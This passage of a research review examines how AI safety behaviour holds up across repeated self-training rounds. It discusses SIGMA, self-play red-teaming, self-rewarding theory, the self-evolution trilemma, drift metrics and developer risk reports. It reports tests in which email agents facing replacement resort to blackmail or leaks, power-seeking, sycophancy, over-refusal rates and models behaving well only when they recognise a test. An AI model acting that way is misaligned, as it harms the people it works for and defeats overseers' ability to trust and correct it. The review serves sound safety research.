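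A fixed reference also has to keep its meaning as the model changes. Chhabra and colleagues found that refusal directions carry over between fine-tuned versions of the same model, and CAE's long run suggests its features remained useful for 5,000 steps. But the refusal direction was a poor guide to safety in the three-task replay experiments, and CAE's transcoders stay frozen while the model they describe keeps training. A low anchor loss therefore cannot replace testing whether the model still refuses.

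## Training rounds aimed at safety itself

Replay and anchoring are meant to preserve refusals while a model trains on something else. A developer can instead use the training rounds to improve safety directly, with the model writing its own difficult cases and training on its better answers. Studies of this approach report safer models, but few ran more than one or two rounds, and the results depend heavily on who judges the answers.

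### How SIGMA works

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, gave a model a written specification of how it should behave and let it do the rest. The team, from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, used Qwen 3.6-27B. The specification has eight sections on being safe, ethical and helpful. The model prepares its training data in three steps:

1. It writes 935 scenarios in which an AI could behave well or badly, guided only by a short list of subject areas and threats.
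2. For each scenario it writes pairs of prompts that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether someone has authorised an action. It adds a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must meet.
3. It checks its own work. The rubric must agree with the specification and separate good sample answers from bad ones, and the model must fail part of the rubric on at least one prompt in the pair. Otherwise the model revises the task.

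This produced 14,274 prompts. The same model then judged answers to them, using the reward

R = (share of rubric points met) × (share of specification sections obeyed)

An answer that meets four of five points and obeys six of eight sections earns 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

The researchers trained two models from the same starting point. They trained the first with SFT. The original model wrote 16 answers to each prompt while shown the specification, software kept the best answer that obeyed every section, and the first model learned to reproduce that answer and its reasoning. This is self-distillation, which made models unsafe in the recursive experiments, but here the teacher never changed and its extra text was about safety. They trained the second model with reinforcement learning on R.

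### What one round achieved

The training prompts were single questions, but most of the tests put the model in other situations. AgentHarm measures how far an agent carries out harmful tasks with software tools. Agentic Misalignment measures how often an email agent that faces replacement resorts to blackmail, leaks or murder. InstrumentalEval tests for power-seeking, and SycophancyEval measures whether a model ends on the correct answer after a user challenges it.

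| Test | Original | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks (lower is safer) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| AgentHarm, harmless tasks (higher is better) | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Agentic Misalignment | 79.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| InstrumentalEval, power-seeking | 56.6% | 19.7% | 28.9% |
| SycophancyEval, correct | 84.2% | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| XSTest, over-refusal | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
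| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 85.2% | 82.0% | 84.2% |

The gains on AgentHarm are convincing because the model completed harmless tasks as well as before. The power-seeking result is harder to interpret. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, the original model refused more often, which lowered its score to 17.1%, better than either trained model.

Zhang and colleagues compared SIGMA with two other methods that use a specification. In Deliberative Alignment, a model answers with the specification in view, then learns to give such answers without it. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers. SIGMA did better than both. For example, the SFT version of Deliberative Alignment left the Agentic Misalignment rate at 11.6%. But both methods used a simpler set of self-written prompts for training, so the comparison mainly shows the value of SIGMA's tasks and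 rubrics. Fine-tuning on STAR-1, a safety data set made with help from stronger models, left the rate at 27.2%.

The improvement depends partly on the model's reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the SFT model's rate on Agentic Misalignment rose from 3.8% to 38.4%, still well below the original model's 84.0%. Later training that changes how the model reasons could therefore undo some of the improvement, much as training on mathematics led other models to reason themselves out of refusing.

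All these results come from a single round of task generation. The researchers leave a second round, in which the improved model would write the tasks, to future work. More data within the round soon stopped helping. Agentic Misalignment fell to 9.8% with one attempt at writing tasks per scenario and to 1.1% with two, but was 3.8% with eight. The model keeps only tasks on which it detects its own failure, so in a second round it would find fewer of them as it improves, and it would never select failures it cannot recognise.

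A version of the specification that covered only safety reduced misalignment the most but lowered the score on AgentHarm's harmless tasks to 66.8. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could reinforce flawed or narrow values in a specification.

### One model as attacker and defender

Self-play is another source of difficult cases. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model alternate between the roles of attacker, which rewrote requests to provoke a mistake, and defender, which answered them. Half of the 26,000 starting requests were harmless. The attacker could win by provoking either a harmful answer or a needless refusal, so the defender could not succeed by refusing everything. A separate classifier, WildGuard, determined which role had won.

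To see whether a changing attacker helps, they also trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Test | Original | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain requests fulfilled | 5.6% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| HarmBench, disguised requests fulfilled | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| WildJailbreak, disguised requests fulfilled | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
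| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| AlpacaEval, conversation quality | 36.9 | 35.5 | 38.1 |

Self-play helped mainly with disguised requests and slightly increased over-refusal. Training for both models also included 30,000 ordinary examples answered by the original model. Without these examples, self-play lowered the conversation score to 21.0. Safety training can therefore weaken other skills, and replay can protect those skills as it protects refusals.

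A model that trains against one judge might learn to score well with that judge without becoming safer. Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested for this by training a 7-billion-parameter model with a different classifier, and WildGuard still scored it as safer than the original. Other judges also found fewer failures under automated attacks. For the 14-billion-parameter model, one attack's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, but a multi-turn attack's fell only from 76% to 66%.

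The paper uses game theory to derive a safety guarantee: no prompt can draw an answer that the judge scores below zero. The guarantee assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero and that training has reached an equilibrium, where neither the attacker nor the defender can do better by changing strategy. If some prompt did draw a negative score, the attacker would use it, and the defender would do better to refuse. Real training may not reach this equilibrium, and an unsafe answer that the judge wrongly approves would still count as safe.

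### Replaying past failures

A defender that trains only against the latest attacks may forget how to handle older ones. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* addresses this with a pool of past failures. With the outside judge's score running from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), the rewards are

defender = (5 − score) / 4 and attacker = 1 − defender

Any case in which a player earns less than 0.5 goes into that player's part of the pool. The software then chooses which cases to replay by the priority

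(1 − r) + √2 × √[ln N / (n + 1)]

where r is the latest reward for the case, n is how often the model has replayed it, and N is the number of cases in that part of the pool. With 80 cases, one that has a reward of 0.25 and no replays gets a priority of 3.7. A case with a reward of 0 and nine replays gets only 1.9. The formula therefore favours bad failures but keeps returning to neglected ones. Once the reward reaches 0.5, the case leaves the pool.

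The researchers trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them with six kinds of automated attack. The attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 39–95%, depending on the attack, to 1.3–3.0%. Without replay it fell to 4.3–5.8%, so self-play accounted for most of the reduction. Results for the other models were similar, though the paper reports both 5.1% and 10.1% for the same test of Vicuna-7B.

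The safety gains came with losses on capability benchmarks. Qwen's score on MMLU fell from 79.5% to 72.6%, and Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 75.3%. The trained models refused 24% to 25% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench, a lower rate than four other defences produced. The paper does not give the original models' refusal rates, so we cannot tell how much over-refusal the training added. Some increase is likely, because all 5,000 starting goals were harmful.

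Training lasted three iterations, and the paper does not report ASR after each one. It does report the pool's size, which grew to about 80 cases per player by step 75 and then stayed near that level as newer failures replaced older ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the model was solving its old problems. But the software stops checking a case once it leaves the pool, so the model could lose that refusal again without anyone noticing. Replay for preserving refusals, by contrast, keeps using stored examples after the model has learned them. The threshold for counting a case as solved is also lenient. An answer with a score of 3 earns exactly 0.5 and passes, although the paper's own safety test counts a 3 as a successful attack.

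### Ten rounds with three roles

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows progress over several rounds more clearly. It trains three separate copies of a Qwen3 model as attacker, defender and evaluator, updating each in turn. The defender earns −1 for a harmful answer, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for an answer that is both safe and helpful.

Over ten iterations, the attack success rate against the 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench, with some fluctuation. On average, each iteration removed about 17.5% of the remaining failures on JailbreakBench and 11% on AIR-Bench, so safety gains, like losses, can compound over rounds. The defender's scores for code, science, mathematics and instruction following each changed by less than one point. The tests did not measure over-refusal, although the reward for helpful answers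 should discourage it.

The evaluators varied widely in accuracy. On a test with three possible labels, the 14-billion-parameter evaluator improved from 97.0% to 98.2%, and the 4-billion-parameter one from 48.2% to 56.2%. The defender trained with the weaker evaluator still became safer, possibly because that evaluator mostly confused refusals with helpful answers, which does less harm than approving dangerous ones. The evaluators also learned from the majority votes of several outside models, so the loop did not rely only on its own models' judgements. Even so, Tan and colleagues warn that a closed loop could amplify evaluation errors over time.

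### What the theory of self-rewarding training proves

A self-rewarding model provides its own reward, with no outside judge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. Each round therefore makes likely answers more likely, while a KL penalty limits how much the model changes.

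Their central quantity measures how unsure the model is:

κ = average over prompts of 1 / p(favourite answer)

The favourite is the single most probable answer. If its probability is 0.01 on every prompt, κ is 100, and if it is 0.9, κ is about 1.1. The paper shows that

κ after T rounds ≤ U + qᵀ(κ₀ − U)

where κ₀ is the starting value, U is a stable level, and q is roughly 1/(1 + √(nc)). Here n is the number of training examples per round, and c is the lowest probability that any favourite answer has in any round. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, q is about 0.09. If κ starts at 100 and U is 2, the limit falls to about 11 after one round and 2.8 after two.

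From this, Fu and colleagues derive a limit on how often the final model is still unsure of its favourite answer. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the favourite has a probability of at most 1 − δ is no more than

[1/(γδ√n)] × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

where γ is the smallest gap, in log-probability, between the favourite and the runner-up. The second term contains the effect of a poor starting model and shrinks exponentially with more rounds. But this helps less than it seems to. Since c covers every round, including the start, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, and the second term is never larger than the first. Extra rounds can therefore improve the guarantee by at most a factor of two.

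The theorem has three main assumptions: the model must be able to represent the ideal result of an update, and both c and γ must stay above zero. If the judge rates its two best answers almost equally, γ is tiny and the guarantee is useless. But a judge that is confidently wrong satisfies all three assumptions, since none of them requires its top-rated answer to be safe or true.

Suppose a model can either comply with a harmful request or refuse it, and complies 60% of the time. With equal weight on the reward and the KL penalty, an exact update squares both probabilities and rescales them. The model then complies 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. Its κ improves from 1.67 to 1.04 as it becomes reliably unsafe. If it had started by refusing 60% of the time, the same process would have made it reliably safe. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds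 build internal consistency and do not fit any outside preference.

### When the judge shares the model's faults

Practical systems don't rely only on the judge's own confidence, but they have similar problems. In SIGMA, reinforcement learning with only the specification reward left the AgentHarm harm score at 26.7, slightly worse than the original 22.6. Improving that score required the detailed rubrics. In a pilot test on the simpler prompts, the judge approved every sampled answer written with access to the specification, so its approval could not have distinguished better answers from worse ones.

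Anthropic had a related problem when it fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declines a chance to act unethically (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). When a language model selected the examples, misalignment on similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting them with the preference model that Anthropic used in training worked even less well. The researchers think the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how to behave in these situations.

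Guiding the model while it wrote worked much better than selecting from its output afterwards. Extra instructions that led Claude to explain its ethical reasoning reduced misalignment to about 3%. In another data set, where Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas, Claude was shown the relevant part of its written principles and rewrote each answer. Misalignment was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. A model given good principles by someone else can therefore produce better training data than its unaided judgement would suggest.

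Testing a judge on a fixed benchmark may not reveal its faults. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) found that changes to a judge's rubric could shift its preferences on other data without reducing its benchmark accuracy, and that models trained on its judgements inherited the shift.

### Whether the gains last through later training

A safety round is of limited use if the next round of mathematics or code training removes its effect. One way to avoid this is to train for safety and these skills at the same time. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of the data in an OpenAI reinforcement-learning run with conversations that reward traits such as honesty and caution. Compared with an equally long run on standard data alone, the model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests and significantly worse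 on three. Its programming score rose from 23.4% to 30.5%. It also refused slightly more everyday requests, 2.7% instead of 1.5%. The improvement came from the reward, since the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness brought no significant improvement.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. Its scores on three broader alignment tests fell by an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. This suggests the new behaviour is hard to undo. But the comparison model had also missed the standard reinforcement learning, so they cannot say which part of the training protected the model.

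Kutasov and colleagues report that the gains from their safety data lasted through later reinforcement learning and grew. However, alignment also improved during that stage in a model trained without the extra data, so the later training probably improved safety by itself. Training only for capability would be a harder test of whether the gains last.

Evidence on safety training earlier in development is mixed. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports that adding safety data between pre-training and fine-tuning makes models more stable during later supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) finds that small amounts of conflicting data can override what a model learned at that stage. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested only SFT and lists as an open question whether the trained behaviour survives later capability-focused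 reinforcement learning.

Safety training may have a lasting effect on a model even after later training reverses the behaviour it taught. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models relearned the behaviour faster when they saw the safety data again. A loop might therefore need only a short safety phase after each capability round, as long as the developer keeps the original data.

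## Closed loops and checks between rounds

Even when a model writes its own safety training data, the loop usually has outside help, such as a specification written by people or a separate judge. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues argue that some outside help is necessary, because a society of AI agents cannot keep improving itself, stay completely isolated and remain as safe as it began, all at once. They call this the self-evolution trilemma.

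### The argument for the trilemma

Wang and colleagues treat a model as a probability distribution over all possible texts. An ideal distribution, π*, gives each text the probability it should have under human safety standards, with nearly all of the probability on a set of safe texts. Nobody can write π* down, so it serves only as a theoretical reference. Wang and colleagues measure the loss of safety by KL(π*‖Pₜ), where Pₜ is the distribution from which the system draws its training texts in round t.

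In each round the agents write texts, filter them by a rule that depends only on their own current state, and train to make the remaining N texts more likely. The system is isolated if, once we know its current weights θₜ, knowing π* would tell us nothing more about the next weights. Human standards can then affect later models only through the starting weights:

π* → θ₀ → D₁ → θ₁ → D₂ → θ₂ → …

The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. It follows that

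I(π*; θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; θₜ)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

The next step concerns sampling. If some group of safe texts A has probability p, the chance that none of them appears among N training texts is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ e^(−Np)

With N = 10,000, a group with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is almost certain to appear. A group with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent. Wang and colleagues then assume that when A and all similar texts are absent, the model becomes less likely to produce A:

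expected Pₜ₊₁(A) ≤ (1 − η) Pₜ(A) + r

Here η is a fraction between 0 and 1, and r is a remainder. Once a group becomes rarer, it is more likely to be absent from the next round too, so the loss can compound. The lost probability goes to unsafe texts or to a narrower range of safe ones, and either shift increases the divergence from π*.

### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

The data processing inequality is a weaker constraint than it seems. It limits how much information the weights contain about human standards, but that information can stay constant across rounds, and the inequality does not limit how the model behaves. The self-jailbreaking models, for example, could still identify harmful requests after they had begun to fulfil them.

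An isolated system can become safer. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 60% of the time, and the filter keeps each answer with a probability equal to the model's own probability of giving it. This filter uses no outside information. If the model learns the filtered distribution exactly each round, its refusal rate reaches 96% in three rounds, as in the earlier example of self-rewarding training. If π* refuses 99% of the time, the divergence falls from 0.46 to about 0.015.

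The conclusion therefore also requires that some safe behaviour is already rare in the training texts, and that this behaviour weakens when it is absent from them. Wang and colleagues' formal result is only that isolated self-evolution "typically" degrades safety once parts of the safe set have become rare. They do not prove that every isolated system reaches that stage, so the word "impossible" in their abstract is too strong.

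The rarity condition is realistic for refusals in a loop that practises only mathematics or code. The assumption about absence is less certain. The upper limit on P(A) levels off at r/η, but Wang and colleagues do not estimate r or η, so that level could be anywhere from near zero to high enough that the loss is harmless. Gemma-2-2B lost refusals more slowly as its long unprotected run went on, which is consistent with a limit well above zero.

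Their model of the loop also has no stored copy of the starting weights, because every agent trains in every round. If the system kept θ₀ and compared each new model with it, the system as a whole would never lose information about π*, even though no new information had entered. Circuit-Anchored Evolution works roughly this way, and Gemma-2-2B's refusal rate fell by only about three points in the long anchored run. Whether this counts as a counterexample depends on how strictly we define "unchanged" safety.

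### How much outside information would be enough

Any new information about π* formally ends isolation, but the theorem does not give the amount needed to make the system safe. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, filtering the data with an outside verifier, periodically returning to a safe checkpoint, adding a small percentage of real-world data, or deleting old memories.

Their sampling argument allows a rough estimate for added data. If one kind of safe behaviour makes up a share q of the outside examples, the chance that at least one of k random examples shows it is

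1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If a behaviour makes up 1% of the examples, a random sample of about 300 per round has a 95% chance of including it at least once. For a behaviour that makes up 0.1%, the sample must be about 3,000. A developer who deliberately picked examples of each behaviour would need far fewer.

Including an example of a behaviour does not guarantee that the behaviour survives. Safety data had little effect in Williams and colleagues' experiments, where user feedback rewarded harmful answers. A pass-or-fail test result carries at most one bit, but it can reverse a large loss if a failure leads the developer to restore a saved model that still has the missing behaviour.

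### Twenty rounds in practice

Wang and colleagues tested two systems of Qwen3-8B agents. In the first, a questioner wrote questions, a solver trained on them by reinforcement learning, and the solver's results were used to update the questioner. In the second, agents discussed a topic and stored summaries in memory. Over 20 rounds, the researchers tracked answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA and to 50 harmful AdvBench requests strengthened by an automated jailbreak attack.

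With reinforcement learning, the attack success rate rose steadily, the average harmfulness of the answers increased from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale, and truthfulness fell. With memory, resistance to the attack declined more slowly, but truthfulness fell faster.

These results add to the evidence of erosion over many rounds, but they do not show that isolation caused it, because the researchers did not run a matching system with outside feedback for comparison. The two systems also differ from the one the theory describes, since one learned from rewards instead of imitating sampled texts and the other stored summaries in memory. The test used only 50 requests, so each answer changes the ASR by two percentage points.

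The paper's other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Wang and colleagues describe threads in which agents joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism or added details to a plan for destroying civilisation. They chose these threads as examples and give no earlier baseline, so the threads illustrate possible failures but do not show that the agents had become less safe.

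### Drift without an attacker

A jailbreak test cannot isolate the decline that the trilemma predicts, because a model may become easier to trick while still refusing every plain request, or the reverse. In their October 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues describe how an agent could drift without an attacker. The agent proposes several updates to its weights, memory or tools, estimates how useful each would be, and keeps one that passes the current safety checks. If those checks are incomplete, repeatedly choosing the most useful update could gradually make the agent less safe.

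Chen and colleagues call this endogenous drift and present it as a possible mechanism, without claiming that usefulness and safety must conflict. They want safety tests along the whole sequence of updates, as well as records of how the agent selected each update. Together, these records can show whether small choices add up. Their survey drew on 683 papers but found little evidence on whether repairs last once an agent resumes adapting.

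A developer could measure drift in safety behaviour by giving every model in the sequence the same plain harmful requests, keeping those requests out of training, and scoring the answers with the same judge. Records of rejected updates would help find the cause. Suppose half of all proposed updates weaken refusals. If 70% of the adopted updates do so, the selection rule favours unsafe changes. If half of the adopted updates do so, the rule is neutral in this respect, and the developer should look at how the system generates its proposals.

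### SAHOO's drift measure and stopping rules

Sahoo and colleagues' SAHOO system, whose truthfulness results appeared earlier, combines several checks in one procedure. After each cycle of revision, it compares the latest answer with the original model's answer and calculates a Goal Drift Index:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

The meaning term is (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity between vectors that represent the two answers. The structure term covers features such as length, lists and code blocks, and the vocabulary term compares how often each token appears. The distribution term compares recent answers, as a group, with the original ones. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and a threshold of 0.44 using answers that people had labelled as drifted or not. They give the number of calibration tasks as six in one place and 18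 in another.

SAHOO also calculates the share of explicit constraints that an answer satisfies, such as using valid code or avoiding fabrication. The researchers call the associated penalty a "constraint-preserving loss", but as they describe it, the software lists the broken constraints in the next prompt and asks the model to fix them. It does not add a term to a training error. The loop stops when any of these conditions holds:

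- Quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row.
- The estimated risk of losing earlier gains in quality exceeds a threshold.
- The answer satisfies none of the constraints.
- The drift index exceeds its threshold.
- The loop reaches its maximum length, 20 cycles in the main experiments.

The constraint rule is very lenient. An answer that broke nine of ten constraints would score 0.1, and the loop would continue. This may explain the many violations in the truthfulness tasks.

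The experiments used 63 tasks each from HumanEval, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Average drift was 0.320 for code, 0.330 for mathematics and 0.354 for truthfulness, all below the threshold of 0.44. But the standard deviation across tasks was 0.12, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about 19% of tasks would have exceeded the threshold. Those tasks should have stopped early, but the researchers report 3,780 cycles in total, which is exactly 20 for each of the 189 tasks.

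They ran no unmonitored loop for comparison, so we cannot tell whether the checks prevented any harm. None of the tasks tested refusals either.

The index measures how much an answer has changed, for better or worse, so correcting a mistake counts as drift. Removing the word "not" from a long answer might reverse its meaning but barely affect the score. Even if the two answers' vectors were unrelated (c = 0), the meaning term would add only 0.19, less than half the threshold. A developer could use the index to choose answers for closer inspection, but it cannot replace direct tests of refusals and honesty.

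### A tolerance for each round and a limit for the whole loop

SAHOO measures drift from the original model, which is its most useful feature for a long loop. This matters because small losses can each pass a comparison with the previous round and still add up, as the compounding example at the start implied.

Suppose a developer accepts a new model if it keeps at least 98% of its predecessor's refusal rate. The original model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and each new model refuses 1.9% fewer than its predecessor. In the table, a second rule also requires the new model to keep at least 95% of the original model's rate.

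| Round | Refusal rate | Share of previous rate | Share of original rate | Passes first rule | Passes both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 95.3% | 98.1% | 96.2% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 93.5% | 98.1% | 94.4% | Yes | No |
| 10 | 81.7% | 98.1% | 82.5% | Yes | No |
| 20 | 67.5% | 98.1% | 68.1% | Yes | No |

With the first rule alone, the developer would accept all twenty models and lose almost a third of the refusals. The second rule stops the loop at round three. The developer can then return to the round-two model or retrain on safety examples. SafeAnchor uses a similar limit to trigger replay.

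Comparing each model with the original also makes the loss easier to distinguish from noise. On a test of 440 requests, the drop between rounds nine and ten is about seven answers. If the two models answered separate random samples of that size, chance alone would typically move the difference by about eleven. The total drop from the original to round ten is about 76 answers. Reusing the same requests reduces the noise in both comparisons, but the total drop is still much easier to detect.

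The limit has to cover each important behaviour separately. If refusals fell while truthfulness rose, an average of the two could stay above 95% throughout. Over-refusal also needs its own upper limit.

### Would outsiders notice a decline between models?

AI developers face a looser version of this problem when one model helps to build the next. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. This is not a closed loop, because people still choose most research goals and judge the results. But the essay warns that today's rare misalignment could compound as models build their successors, and that developers might be unable to build tools to detect this.

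In the essay, Anthropic compares successive Claude models on coding and research skills, but not on refusals or honesty. An automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed code changes, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. The reviewer is useful, but it may share the faults of the model that wrote the code because both come from the same family, as with self-judged training.

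Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that experience with earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This argument has the same weakness as comparing each round only with the last, because a fault missed in earlier models would make later ones look safer than they are. Anthropic also relies on other evidence, including a separate alignment assessment. It acknowledges limitations, including that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could match its predecessor's score while being less safe in use.

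*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. This affected Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, and it shows that a developer can miss a lapse in safety for most of a year. The gap was in a safeguard around the models, so it is not evidence that a model's own behaviour had declined.

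Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, a serious decline in safety behaviour could go unnoticed even inside the company. Their October review was brief and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

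METR had much more access for a November study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers therefore cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

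Publishing more scores would solve only part of this problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standardised safety claims that others could verify, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. A developer could address both concerns by testing every new model on the same fixed questions and on some that no developer has seen. The fixed questions would make successive models comparable, and higher scores on them than on the unseen questions would suggest that training had targeted the fixed set.
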